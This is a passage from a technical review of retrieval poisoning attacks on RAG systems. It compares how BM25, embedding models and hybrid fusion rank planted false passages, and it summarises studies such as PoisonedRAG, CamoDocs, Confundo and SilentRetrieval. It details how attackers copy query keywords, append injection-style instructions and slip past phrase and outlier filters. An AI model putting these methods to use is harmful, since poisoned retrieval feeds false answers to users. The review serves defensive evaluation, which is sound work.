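In a 150-word passage, two occurrences multiply the weight by 1.23 and one occurrence by 0.82. The genuine passage scores

$$(9.21+4.61)\times 1.23+3.00\times 0.82\approx 19.4$$

Length explains about half of the gap. A 50-word genuine passage with the same counts of the question's words would score 27.4. The rest comes from vocabulary. The attacker started from the question, but the biographer had no reason to anticipate its wording and wrote "won" instead of "recipient" and "club" instead of "team".

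With only three of the six words, "Brownlow", "medal" and "2007", the planted passage would score 21.7 and still win. Repeating words, known as keyword stuffing, also helps, but saturation limits the gain. Three copies of the question raise the score from 36.3 to 50.1, and more copies can never raise it above 70.2.

### Why embedding models reward the same text

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found that embedding models often share BM25's mistake, even though people use them to match meaning where wording differs. The team tested eight models on pairs of documents for 250 factual questions. One document in each pair named the question's subject twice and then gave a sentence about it that did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. Contriever scored the document with the answer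 higher in 0.4% of pairs. ReasonIR, the best of the eight, did so in 8.0%.

In separate tests, the models gave higher scores to documents that used the exact form of a name in the question, repeated that name, were short, or put the relevant sentence first. BM25 also rewards exact matches, repetition and short length, but not the position of the relevant sentence. The combined test was deliberately hard, since few genuine passages bury their answer in unrelated text, so the 0.4% and 8.0% are not estimates of how often real searches fail. But they show that a short passage full of the question's words can outscore a passage containing the answer on both kinds of scorer.

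Copying the question is not always enough for an embedding model, though. When Tamber and Lin put one copy in front of an unrelated passage, the passage reached the top 5 for 0% to 4.3% of queries on four models and 18.4% on the fifth. With three copies, the rates were the 34% to 47% given earlier. With three copies of only the query's keywords, they were 13% to 32%. The keywords alone would do almost as well as the full question in BM25, because it ignores word order and most systems give common words little or no weight.

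A false answer is normally about the same subject as the question, which makes the attacker's job easier than in that test. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG places the question in front of a short false claim. Zou and colleagues compared this with the claim alone and with a white-box version that optimizes the opening for Contriever:

| Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
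|---|---|---|---|
| False claim alone | 48% | 36% | 99% |
| Question, then false claim | 96% | 89% | 100% |
| Opening optimized for Contriever, then false claim | 100% | 94% | 100% |

Copying the question worked nearly as well as having access to the model's weights. Results were similar on a fine-tuned Contriever and on ANCE, where copying filled 91% to 100% of the places. The passages don't need to transfer from one model to another because the attacker never optimized them for a particular model. All three retrievers were dense, but the BM25 formula suggests that adding keyword matching would, if anything, help these passages. The common fusion rules cannot keep out a passage that comes first in both the keyword and embedding rankings.

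### Copied queries against a hybrid

Sung and colleagues tested this with 300 queries from SciFact (5,183 documents) and 323 from the medical collection NFCorpus (3,633 documents). For each query, they planted five passages, each containing the full query followed by a prompt-injection-style instruction. The hybrid used reciprocal rank fusion to combine the top 100 results from BM25 and latent semantic analysis (LSA). The table shows the share of queries with at least one of their five planted passages in the top 10.

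| Retriever | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 87.6% |
| LSA | 100% | 82.4% |
| Hybrid of BM25 and LSA | 100% | 91.0% |
| BGE-small, a compact modern embedding model | 100% | 98.8% |

On NFCorpus, the hybrid was more exposed than either retriever alone, though it exceeded BM25 by only about 11 queries. This can happen because a passage that just misses the top 10 in one list can still make the combined top 10 if it ranks well in the other. Planting one passage per query instead of five lowered exposure by only two points on NFCorpus and not at all on SciFact.

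The planted passages also pushed relevant documents down. Sung and colleagues measured ranking quality with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. The hybrid's score fell 61% on SciFact (from 0.465 to 0.183) and 40% on NFCorpus (from 0.267 to 0.160). On SciFact, 54.7% of attacked queries still had at least one relevant document in the top 10, compared with 66.3% before the attack, so a language model would often receive the poisoned text and the genuine evidence together.

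The main limitation is that the hybrid's semantic half was LSA, which derives its vectors from the pattern of words across documents. LSA therefore has more in common with BM25 than a modern embedding model does, and the two might be expected to fail together. The BGE-small result suggests that a modern model would not have helped much. When BGE-small ran alone and the planted passages contained only the query's text, exposure was 100% on both collections. On SciFact, BM25 also put all five planted passages in its top 10 for practically every query. For those queries, at least one planted passage was therefore in both models' top 10, and reciprocal rank fusion would usually keep such a passage in the combined top 10. Sung and colleagues did not run this combination or test any larger embedding model.

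The collections are also small, with a few thousand documents each. A larger collection would contain more genuine passages with most of a query's words, and these could push some of the planted passages out of the results. Zou and colleagues' attack still worked on dense retrieval among millions of passages. Thornton's hybrid blocked gradient-guided attacks on a collection larger than these, but those attacks did not try to match the query's words.

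### How many of the words does an attacker need?

An attacker rarely knows the exact question in advance, so Sung and colleagues also planted passages containing only two or four of the question's words, chosen at random after excluding common words. Each passage still included the appended instruction.

| Queries | Average number of usable words | Exposure with two words | Exposure with four words |
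|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, all 300 | 8.3 | 50.7% | 94.0% |
| SciFact, 162 long queries | 10.6 | 39.5% | 89.5% |
| NFCorpus, all 323 | 2.5 | 84.8% | 90.1% |

The row for long SciFact queries is the most informative. Two words made up a fifth of the average query there, and four made up two-fifths. The high NFCorpus figures are weak evidence about partial knowledge because two words covered the whole query in 57.6% of cases.

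An attacker who can guess the subject of a question can probably guess several of its words, particularly the names, which tend to have the highest BM25 weights. This test ignored those weights and chose words at random. But it chose them from the real queries, whereas an attacker who is guessing would sometimes pick words that the user never typed.

The hybrid's exposure rose to 100% when the collection held five planted passages for each of the 323 NFCorpus queries at once. Planted passages took an average of 6.2 of the top 10 places, including some written for other queries. They made up 31% of the collection in this test, far more than most attackers could manage.

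### Filtering passages that resemble the query

One defense is to discard passages that overlap the query too closely. Sung and colleagues tried a filter that measures what share of the query's words a passage contains, giving rarer words more weight. It rejects any passage whose share reaches a threshold and moves down the list until it has ten acceptable passages. At a threshold of 0.95, it removed every passage that contained the full query. How much the filter harmed ordinary searches, with no attack under way, differed sharply between the collections.

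| | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking quality without a filter | 0.465 | 0.267 |
| Ranking quality, threshold 0.95 | 0.440 | 0.134 |
| Ranking quality, threshold 0.40 | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Exposure to four-word passages, threshold 0.95 | 78.0% | 22.3% |
| Exposure to four-word passages, threshold 0.40 | 5.3% | 0.3% |

The filter barely reduced ranking quality on SciFact but halved it on NFCorpus, most likely because NFCorpus queries are shorter. Relevant documents often contain both words of a two-word medical query but seldom contain every word of a long scientific claim. The strict threshold also let through most of the four-word passages on SciFact. Lowering it to 0.40 stopped nearly all of them but made the search engine useless.

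This filter works against the hybrid it protects because BM25 ranks passages higher for containing the query's words, and the filter removes the passages that contain the most of them. A poisoned passage gets through if it has enough of these words to rank well but too few to trigger the filter, and most good genuine passages are in the same range.

Matching the query as a phrase is more selective. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) removed a retrieved passage only if some stretch of it was more than 80% similar to the query, character by character. Without an attack, the filter lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 49.3% to 49.0% on HotpotQA, from 56.1% to 55.6% on Natural Questions, and from 47.7% to 45.1% on MS MARCO. With the filter in place, PoisonedRAG attacks succeeded 7% to 12% of the time.

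The filter probably does little harm only if users ask full questions. A genuine passage rarely repeats a twelve-word question, but a relevant medical article may well contain a two-word query exactly, and the filter would remove it. Jung and colleagues did not test short keyword queries.

An attacker can also paraphrase the question, as Bin Munir and colleagues did to get past their overlap filter. To counter this, Jung and colleagues used a small language model to check each passage for paraphrases of the query. This held a paraphrasing version of PoisonedRAG to 8.2% on HotpotQA, but it required a model call for every retrieved passage.

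Tamber and Lin instead trained a classifier to recognize inserted text. One version missed at most 2.2% of passages with an inserted query and wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 3.2% of genuine passages, depending on the collection. A second version differed only in the unrelated sentences used to train it, but it missed up to 11.6% of inserted queries and wrongly flagged 12.6% of genuine posts in a collection of financial discussions. A defender would have to test such a classifier on the system's own documents.

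### Does leaving out the query forfeit the keyword score?

*CamoDocs* is an attack designed to escape these filters. A language model writes background text on the question's subject and separate text supporting a false answer. The attack combines a piece of each into a planted passage, without inserting the question itself. It also changes words in the background piece to spread out the passages' embeddings, which makes them harder for clustering defenses to spot.

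Jung and colleagues planted ten passages per question and retrieved five. They also tested a version with the question added back, to show how leaving it out affects the attack. The figures are attack success rates with Contriever and Llama-3.1-8B. The outlier filter removes the two most unusual of the five retrieved passages and does not consider overlap with the query.

| Defense and attack | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
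|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter, CamoDocs | 75.2% | 40.4% | 27.7% |
| Phrase filter, CamoDocs with question | 7.8% | 7.2% | 11.9% |
| Outlier filter, CamoDocs | 76.1% | 41.7% | 24.5% |
| Outlier filter, CamoDocs with question | 76.1% | 71.3% | 69.8% |

Leaving the question out of the poisoned passage evades the phrase filter. Under the outlier filter, leaving it out doesn't reduce the attack's success on HotpotQA but lowers it by about 30 points on Natural Questions and 45 on MS MARCO. Retrieval rates for Zou and colleagues' false claims followed the same order. Without the question, the claims were retrieved almost every time on HotpotQA and less than half the time on the other two. Much of the drop in success therefore probably occurs because the passages are retrieved less often, even though the retriever was purely dense. Some of it may come from the language model, since repeating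 the question could also make the model more likely to give the false answer.

A hybrid might increase that penalty, but Jung and colleagues tested only three embedding models, without BM25. One of the passages they print targets the Brownlow Medal question from the worked example, which allows a rough check. The word changes turned "Brownlow" into "Deluxelow", and the passage contains neither "2007" nor "recipient". With the same invented word frequencies, it scores about 7.6 on BM25, or 12.6 if the search engine treats "team's" as "team" and "played" as "play", compared with 19.4 for the genuine passage. Any passage of average length that mentions the Brownlow Medal once would score 13.8, so this one would probably fall outside BM25's top 100. Its score under reciprocal rank fusion would then depend entirely on its rank in the dense list.

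The other three printed examples vary in how many of the question's keywords they keep. A passage about a pop duo's first number-one single names neither singer. A passage on whether *Aladdin* and *Song of the South* came from the same company keeps all the important words of the question, and one about a compilation album keeps the album's title and "Rock and Roll Hall of Fame". Four examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the attack's passages lose their keyword score on some questions and keep it on others.

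The loss seems to be a side effect of how the attack works. Its optimizer changes words to spread out the embeddings, whether or not those words matter to BM25. Splitting the text can also leave "he" or "the team" in place of a name in the piece with the false answer. If the medal passage had kept "Brownlow" and "2007", it would score about 19.9 even without stemming, slightly above the genuine passage. It would contain about 70% of the question's words by weight, well below the 0.95 threshold. A passage can therefore compete on keywords without copying the question.

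### False claims spread over ordinary prose

Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, tested an attack that deliberately keeps the question's keywords. For each question, a language model writes five short reference-style passages. Each must include the question's main names and terms, while only about a fifth of its text supports the false answer. One passage might state the false answer briefly, and another might only blur the difference between the false and correct answers. The attack relies on several of these passages reaching the prompt together.

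Pereira and colleagues tested BM25, a dense BGE model and a graph-based retriever, which also uses links between documents, on 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They varied the number of passages retrieved, the number of databases and the language model, giving 108 configurations. BM25 was generally the most vulnerable, which they attribute to the words the planted passages share with the question.

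The differences between retrievers were modest. After adjusting for the other factors, graph-based retrieval lowered exposure by 6.8 percentage points relative to BM25. The dense model's effect was smaller than the five largest effects, which were all at least 3.5 points. Retrieving five passages instead of two had a larger effect than the choice of retriever, raising exposure by 14.1 points. The dense model also had no consistent advantage in the final answers, and its benefit on MS MARCO shrank when the system retrieved more passages.

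Pereira and colleagues did not test a hybrid, but their results suggest that fusing BM25 with this dense model would do little against such passages, because each retriever alone was about equally likely to return at least one. The averages don't show whether the two failed on the same questions. If they often failed on different ones, accepting only passages that both returned would keep out more of the planted text.

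A filter would also have trouble catching these passages. They need not repeat the question word for word, so phrase matching should miss most of them. They do contain the question's main terms, but so does a good genuine passage on the same subject.

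## How well can attackers optimize against keyword matching and several embedding models at once?

An attacker who knows the question can write a passage that ranks high on BM25 and on several embedding models, including one the attacker never optimized for. The main evidence is *Confundo*, in which Hu and colleagues trained a small language model to write such passages. They almost always reached the top 3 on every retriever tested, including BM25 and a hybrid search engine. However, the collections were probably small, and nobody seems to have shown the same success for universal passages.

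### The joint objective

Write K(q, p) for the keyword match between a query q and a passage p, and E₁ to E_n for the embedding models. A joint attack looks for the passage that maximizes

$$J_{\text{avg}}(p)=\lambda\,K(q,p)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(E_i(q),E_i(p)\big)$$

where λ sets how much the keyword match counts. A universal attack would average this quantity over many queries.

With an average, high scores on some models can make up for a low score on another. The attacker could instead try to raise whichever score is lowest:

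$$J_{\text{worst}}(p)=\min\big\{K(q,p),\ \cos(E_1(q),E_1(p)),\ \dots,\ \cos(E_n(q),E_n(p))\big\}$$

The two objectives can favor different passages, as this invented example with three embedding models shows:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Passage B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Suppose that a similarity of 0.75 is enough for 10th place on each model. An attacker who maximizes the average similarity would choose passage A, which misses the third model's top 10. An attacker who maximizes the lowest similarity would choose passage B, which reaches the top 10 on all three. A system that requires all three models to agree would admit B and reject A. Reciprocal rank fusion would also rank B higher if A is missing from the third list, because B's three 10th places earn 0.043 points and even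 two first places would earn A only 0.033. A weighted sum of similarities could rank A higher. The better objective therefore depends on the fusion rule, which the attacker may not know.

The worst-score objective also needs all the scores to be on a common scale, which raw similarities are not. In tests by Ben-Tov and Sharif, statements unrelated to the query had an average cosine of 0.69 on E5 and 0.02 on MiniLM. The lowest raw score may simply come from the model that tends to give the lowest scores.

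Hu and colleagues used an average objective, and no study of text retrieval seems to have compared that with a worst-case objective. The closest work is on image classifiers, where *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports that a worst-case method transferred better than earlier attacks. The parallel is loose because text can't be adjusted in small steps as pixels can.

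### Training a language model to write the passages

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The keyword part of the reward is the word-counting part of BM25. It omits the weight for rare words because the attacker can't see the collection to tell which words are rare. The semantic part is the average cosine similarity across three public embedding models: BGE-small, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and Contriever.

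The reward also favors passages that read fluently, make a stand-in language model give the attacker's answer, and still work when the user rewords the question. Training also splits passages at random, because a real system may cut a document in the middle of the planted text.

In the tests, the attacker planted one passage per question, averaging 31 words, and the system retrieved three passages. The questions came from three datasets: one about the Harry Potter books, one about news stories (NewsQA), and one about text extracted from document images (OCR-Bench). The team tested six retrievers. Three were the embedding models used in training, and the others were the embedding model e5-base-v2, BM25, and DSRC, an open-source hybrid engine.

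Retrieval was near-perfect on all six. Each question had only one planted passage, so the retrieval rate equals exposure at a cutoff of 3, a stricter cutoff than most of the transfer studies used. The result for e5-base-v2 is the clearest evidence of transfer to an unknown embedding model. BM25 was not really unknown, since the reward contained much of its formula. The result for the hybrid engine is harder to generalize because the paper doesn't specify which embedding model or fusion rule it uses.

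The passages also made a system running Llama3-8b give the attacker's answer 88% of the time on the Harry Potter questions. The next best attack, AuthChain, succeeded 54% of the time with passages nearly four times as long. The success rate was between 86% and 92% across a range of other language models, and adding a reranker lowered it only to 78%.

The main reason for caution is that the near-perfect rates may not hold in a large collection, where a planted passage would have more good competitors. The paper doesn't report the size of its collections, but their subject matter suggests they were modest. If one consisted only of the seven Harry Potter novels (about 1.1 million words), the system's 128-token chunks would give roughly 11,000 passages, compared with 8.8 million in MS MARCO.

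### How much the joint training contributed

Hu and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time and retrained the model:

| Training | Planted passage retrieved | Attacker's answer given (Llama3-8b) |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 100% | 88% |
| No retrieval terms | 66% | 61% |
| No fluency term | 93% | 72% |
| No terms for rewording and splitting | 91% | 59% |
| No term for the attacker's answer | 5% | 6% |

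The system still retrieved two-thirds of the passages when retrieval was not rewarded. A passage written to give a false answer to a question is about that question, so it already contains many of the right words. This high starting rate also fits the suspicion that competition was weak.

The version in the last row kept its rewards for keyword match and similarity, yet retrieval fell to 5%, and Hu and colleagues don't explain why. The drop suggests that the parts of the reward interact during training, so the 34-point difference between the first two rows may not measure the effect of the retrieval terms alone. They also didn't remove the keyword term by itself, so it's unclear whether the passages needed it to rank high on BM25.

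A separate experiment varied the number of embedding models. Training on a single model raised attack success mainly against systems that used that same model. Training on all three raised it against systems using any of the three, and also against e5-base-v2, BM25 and the hybrid engine. Better retrieval of the poisoned passages is the most likely cause, but the experiment counted false answers and didn't directly measure which passages were retrieved.

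The improvement on BM25 fits the earlier suggestion that passages fool several embedding models through relevant wording, which BM25 also scores highly. Few quirks work on three models at once, so training on all three probably pushes the writer toward relevant wording.

### Obstacles to joint optimization

A change to a passage can raise its score on one embedding model and lower it on another. Studies of altered images have found this kind of conflict. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), an image optimized for three models at once was less effective on those models than images optimized for each one separately. *Medusa* (2025), on medical systems that retrieve both images and text, warns that an input optimized for several models can overfit to some of them when the models differ in design and training data. Hu and colleagues report no such loss of effectiveness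 for text.

Different tokenizers make it harder to combine gradients from several models. A gradient indicates which token to change, but one model may treat a word as a single token while another splits it into three, so their gradients don't line up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Joint-GCG* that an attacker can combine them anyway by learning a mapping between the two vocabularies and then using individual characters to match up the tokens. They combined an embedding model with the language model that writes the answer, not two embedding models, but the mismatch is of the same kind. The alignment took about two hours on one graphics card for each pair of models and raised attack success by between 0 and 2.3 percentage points across six tests.

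Such a small gain suggests that attackers can often do without aligned gradients. *SilentRetrieval*, for example, measures fluency with a model whose tokenizer differs from the retriever's. It uses a rough signal to propose changes, then scores the resulting text exactly with both models. An attacker can use any number of models this way, because they can all score the same finished text.

Fluency limits weaken some attacks more than others. When *SilentRetrieval* tightened its limit on how improbable the text could be, top-10 exposure on Contriever fell from 84.6% to 76.3%. Loosening the limit raised exposure to 87.9%. In *Confundo*, by contrast, dropping the fluency term lowered retrieval from 100% to 93%. This is probably because *SilentRetrieval* replaces words in an existing passage, where each unnatural substitution can raise similarity a little, whereas a language model that writes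 the whole passage can choose relevant words and fluent sentences together.

If the attacker knows the question, passage length is a minor obstacle, since even a 31-word passage has room for the question's main words and a false claim.

*SilentRetrieval* also includes a test in which these pressures do seem to limit the attacker. The defended system combined BM25 with Contriever and then applied a reranker. The adapted attack added a keyword-matching term and the reranker's score to its objective.

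| Defense | Exposure before adapting (top 10) | Exposure after adapting | Time per document after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | – | – |
| Reranker | 73.2% | 79.4% | 42 minutes |
| BM25 and reranker | 67.3% | 71.6% | 51 minutes |

The adapted attack recovered more than half of its lost exposure against the reranker alone, but only a quarter against BM25 and the reranker together. The paper attributes the difference to the difficulty of satisfying three scorers within the fluency limit. It doesn't test the adapted attack on a hybrid without a reranker, so the keyword term's contribution is unknown.

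Several differences could explain why *SilentRetrieval* reached the top 10 for only 71.6% of queries while *Confundo* achieved near-perfect retrieval. *SilentRetrieval* searched 361,000 passages, kept its documents close to genuine ones, and included a reranker in its BM25 test. *Confundo* could use whatever text scored best, and its collections were probably much smaller. Even so, the defense did not stop the *SilentRetrieval* attack, which still succeeded for most queries.

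### Why a known question makes the attack easier

BM25 is the easiest scorer to add to a joint objective. The attacker can calculate the effect of adding a word without any gradient, and can guess which words are rare without seeing the collection.

Attackers don't need gradients for the embedding models either. *RefineRAG* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) started with passages that a language model had written to support a false answer, then replaced words one at a time. It scored each candidate with a stand-in retriever, Contriever, and kept the replacements that raised the score most. The attacker planted five passages per question, and the system retrieved five. Planted passages made up 89% of those retrieved on Natural Questions and 70% on MS MARCO, up from 73% and 54% without the word replacements.

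The passages also worked on retrievers that weren't used in the search. On Natural Questions, a system with Llama-2 gave the attacker's answer for 90% of questions with Contriever, 82% with a fine-tuned Contriever, and about 70% with ANCE. The study didn't test BM25 and lists keyword retrievers as an open question. But the search only compares scores, so an attacker could add a BM25 score to the Contriever score. The same is true of the search by Chang and colleagues.

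The *RefineRAG* passages may already score fairly well on BM25, because the search keeps the question's keywords and changes other words. On Natural Questions, the passages kept about 55% of the question's words in their original order, compared with 100% for passages that copied the question. This measure counts common words as well as rare ones, so it only roughly indicates the keyword score.

Attackers do better against both keyword matching and embedding models when they start from relevant text. In *SilentRetrieval*, compared with starting from the top-ranked passage, starting from a random on-topic passage lowered exposure by 6.3 points, and starting from a random passage on any subject lowered it by 22.1 points. Those figures are for Contriever alone, but off-topic text would hurt the attacker even more on BM25.

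More optimization doesn't always lead to more false answers. When *RefineRAG* ran its word search for 15 rounds instead of 10, the share of retrieved passages that were planted rose from 70% to 74% on MS MARCO, but attack success with Llama-2 fell from 83% to 81%. The drop is only two questions out of 100, but it fits the general problem that words chosen to raise a retrieval score can weaken the claim the attacker wants the language model to repeat.

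### The extra cost to the attacker

Calculating a keyword score takes almost no computation. Each additional embedding model has to score every candidate passage, so the attacker's cost should grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Chang and colleagues paid about $0.21 per query to attack one commercial model. Scoring the same number of candidates on four models at that price would cost about $0.84 per query, although a joint search might need more candidates to succeed.

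*SilentRetrieval* gives a more direct comparison. Its standard attack took 15 minutes per document, and the version adapted to BM25 and a reranker took 51. Most of the increase came from the reranker, since adapting to that alone took 42 minutes. This suggests that adding the keyword term took roughly nine more. For 100 questions, the full adaptation would take 85 hours of computing instead of 25, and an attacker could divide the work among several machines.

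*Confundo* does most of its computation during training. Once trained, the language model can write a passage for a new question without a separate search. Hu and colleagues measured 74% attack success on NewsQA questions that the model had not seen in training, compared with 83% on questions from the training set. A model trained only on Harry Potter questions reached 78% on the same unseen news questions. An attacker could therefore train once and reuse the model on other subjects.

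These costs would not deter an attacker with a serious motive. Predicting what users will ask is probably harder, though the exact wording matters less than it did for earlier attacks. Rewording the questions lowered *Confundo*'s success by 7%, while other attacks lost a further 40% to 50%.

### Passages meant for many questions

Hu and colleagues call their trained model universal because it can write passages for new questions, but each passage still targets one question that the attacker knows. The attacks in *SilentRetrieval*'s adaptive test, *RefineRAG* and Thornton's study are also query-specific. None of these studies shows that a single passage can rank highly under BM25 and several embedding models for a wide range of unseen questions.

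The closest test of that idea used images instead of text. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that retrieve pictures of document pages. They planted one image, optimized to be retrieved for any question. The attack could succeed when they optimized the image for the models the system used. The systems were robust to universal attacks by an attacker who did not know the models, even though the methods tried included optimizing one image over several embedding models at once. The collections held only 1,000 and 1,538 pages, so the planted image faced limited competition from genuine pages. The systems also did not use BM25, and adding it would have made the attack harder.

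Universal attacks on text are difficult even against one embedding model. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's test, 100 universal passages reached the top 10 for only 5% to 20% of unseen queries on most of the nine models. Requiring the same passages to work on other models too can't raise the highest similarity they could reach on any one model, so an attack on several models at once would probably do worse.

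Copying queries into passages works well only when the attacker knows the target query. When Ben-Tov and Sharif filled passages with sample queries, none reached the top 100 for unseen general queries. When they used the same method to target one known query, the passage reached the top 10 for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the model.

BM25 adds a problem that better optimization can't remove, because an attacker who hasn't seen the question has no reason to include its rare words. For the Brownlow Medal question from the previous section, a universal passage might happen to include "team", "2007" and "play", since many questions use such words. At average length, it would score 9.0. A genuine passage of the same length that mentions the Brownlow Medal once would score 13.8. The word "Brownlow" carries a third of the question's total weight, and about 100 passages in the example collection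 contain it.

A passage aimed at one topic avoids much of this difficulty. Most questions about Harry Potter contain the word "Potter", so a planted passage can match an important keyword in questions the attacker has never seen. Against embedding models alone, Ben-Tov and Sharif's topic attacks did much better than their universal ones. Nobody seems to have tested a topic attack against keyword matching and embedding models together, but it looks more feasible than a universal one because the topic's name helps the passage score well on both.

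A collection on a narrow subject can also be easier to attack. Passages that Ben-Tov and Sharif optimized on general web queries did notably better against the specialist questions in SciFact (science) and FiQA (finance). Users of a company's internal search system also tend to ask about a limited set of products, people and procedures. An attacker who knows those names could prepare for many of the users' questions without knowing their exact wording.

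## How should a defender choose and test the combination, and what does it cost?

Adding BM25 to an embedding model takes few extra resources, and it usually improves ordinary search slightly if the embedding model gets most of the weight. Equal weighting can noticeably worsen results when the embedding model is strong. No study seems to have compared how different weights or fusion rules affect both search quality and exposure to poisoned passages, so a defender has to choose some settings by reasoning and then test them on the system's own documents.

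### Which scorers to combine

The usual measure of search quality, nDCG@10, scores the top ten results from 0 to 100 (or 0 to 1), giving more credit when relevant documents are nearer the top. In the April 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, BM25 averaged 42.0 on the 13 datasets of BEIR, a benchmark of varied search tasks, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model averaged 64.9. BM25 beat Qwen3 on only one dataset, Touché-2020 (44.4 against 35.7), which consists of arguments on debatable questions.

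Replacing a fragile embedding model can improve search as well as block universal passages. In the same comparison, Contriever averaged 47.3 and GTE 62.8.

BM25's low average doesn't settle whether it helps in a combination, since it may find documents that the embedding model misses. Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, measured this on seven BEIR datasets with five embedding models. These are their results for the newest, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

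| Dataset | BM25 | Qwen3 alone | Weighted sum, α = 0.7 | RRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 66.5 | 69.9 | 72.8 | 71.6 |
| FiQA | 23.6 | 46.7 | 46.9 | 38.9 |
| NFCorpus | 32.5 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 36.0 |
| ArguAna | 41.4 | 67.4 | 63.8 | 56.0 |
| SciDocs | 15.8 | 22.7 | 22.5 | 20.1 |
| TREC-COVID | 65.6 | 89.2 | 89.7 | 87.3 |
| Quora | 78.9 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 86.5 |
| Average | 46.3 | 59.8 | 60.1 | 56.6 |

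The weighted sum improved quality on five datasets, but its average gain was only 0.3 points. RRF lowered quality on five datasets, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Across all five embedding models, the weighted sum beat the embedding model alone in 33 of 35 cases, and both exceptions involved Qwen3.

Average scores also hide losses on individual queries. With BGE-small, the weighted sum lowered the score for 8% to 21% of queries, depending on the dataset, and raised it for 12% to 72%. Most of the losses came from reordering within the top ten. Relevant documents dropped out of the top ten for 1% to 7% of queries, which matters more in RAG because those documents are then not passed to the language model.

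Results for larger models are mixed. In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026) fused BM25 with seven embedding models on BRIGHT, the benchmark of reasoning-heavy questions. With equal weights, fusion raised the score of a weaker model, BGE, from 13.7 to 17.2, but lowered GTE-Qwen2's from 23.3 to 21.3 and ReasonIR's from 24.1 to 21.2. A fixed weight favoring the embedding model might have reduced those losses, but they did not try one. In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) found modest but consistent gains on patents from fusing BM25 with five strong models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. BM25 was closer to the best model there, scoring 15.3 against 19.7.

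The size of the gap between the two scorers probably explains much of this. In *Balancing the Blend*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that RRF can score below the better of its two components when the other is weak. On a Chinese news dataset, keyword search scored 22.2, the embedding model 54.3, and the combination 44.0. On their version of Touché, keyword search scored 65.0 alone and 60.4 when combined with the weaker embedding model.

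A third ranking may be worth adding. When Wang and colleagues added a learned sparse ranking to BM25 and the embedding model, RRF's quality improved on nine of 11 datasets. With a third list, an attacker also gains less from ranking first in one list. However, the study's learned sparse and embedding rankings both came from one model, BGE-M3, so one attack might raise a passage in both, though nobody seems to have tested this.

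### Which fusion rule and weight

The fusion rule that gives the best search results may not be the most secure. RRF ignores how far one passage outscores another, which helps against passages with extreme scores, but it also gives a weak BM25 ranking as much influence as a strong embedding model. Many defenders get RRF from their search software without choosing it. In a September 2026 survey of documentation, Chauhan and Agarwal found that RRF was the recommended or only fusion method in Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and LangChain's ensemble retriever. OpenSearch averages min-max scaled scores by default, and Weaviate switched from rank fusion to min-max scaling after internal benchmarks.

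One compromise is to weight the two rankings. On the five datasets where BGE-small clearly beat BM25, RRF with weights of 0.7 for BGE-small and 0.3 for BM25 recovered 25% to 73% of the quality that plain RRF lost relative to the weighted sum. But this weakens the protection. A passage that ranks first in the dense list and is absent from BM25's now ranks below only the genuine passages that are 27th or better in both lists, instead of 61st or better.

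For a weighted sum, the evidence on quality favors an α of about 0.6 to 0.7 when the embedding model is clearly stronger, and about 0.5 when the two retrievers are close in strength. With BGE-small, the average score across seven datasets was 54.1 for the embedding model alone, 56.0 at α = 0.7, 55.4 at 0.5 and 51.9 at 0.3. Chauhan and Agarwal also chose a weight for each dataset using only the other six. The resulting scores were within 1.4 points of those from the best weight on six datasets, and 3.1 points lower on TREC-COVID.

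The evidence on security is not enough to identify a best weight, although Thornton recommends an α of 0.5 or less. Moving from 0.7 to 0.5 would lower the retrieval score by about half a point with BGE-small and possibly more with a stronger model. A defender could reasonably start from the weight that gives the best search results and lower it only if a test shows that doing so reduces exposure.

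### How many candidates, and whether to hide the components

Each candidate list should be much longer than the number of passages that go into the prompt, so that genuine passages have room to appear in both lists. This advice is based on reasoning about the fusion rule. A hundred passages per list is a sensible starting point, and Chauhan and Agarwal merged two lists of that length in less than 0.1 milliseconds. However, Wang and colleagues found that longer lists did not recover the quality a combination lost to a weak ranking.

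Keeping the components secret doesn't reduce search quality, but a defender should not rely on it because attackers can often identify an embedding model from its results. Choosing a model at random for each query lowers search quality compared with using the best model alone, and it requires a full index for each model. A system that split queries evenly between Qwen3 and Contriever would average 56.1 on BEIR if each kept its usual score, 8.8 points below Qwen3 alone.

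### What the extra scorers cost to run

Each extra embedding model needs its own index of the whole collection and its own embedding of every query. BM25 needs only a word index. Chauhan and Agarwal measured the costs on a desktop-class computer without a separate graphics card. These are the figures for TREC-COVID's 171,332 abstracts, with the embedding models' indexing times extrapolated from a sample:

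| Component | Index size | Time to build | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 266 MB | 11.5 seconds | 4.3 ms |
| BGE-small | 263 MB | 71 minutes | about 10 ms |
| BGE-large | 702 MB | 9.7 hours | Not reported |
| Reranker, 30 candidates | None | None | About 1.6 seconds |

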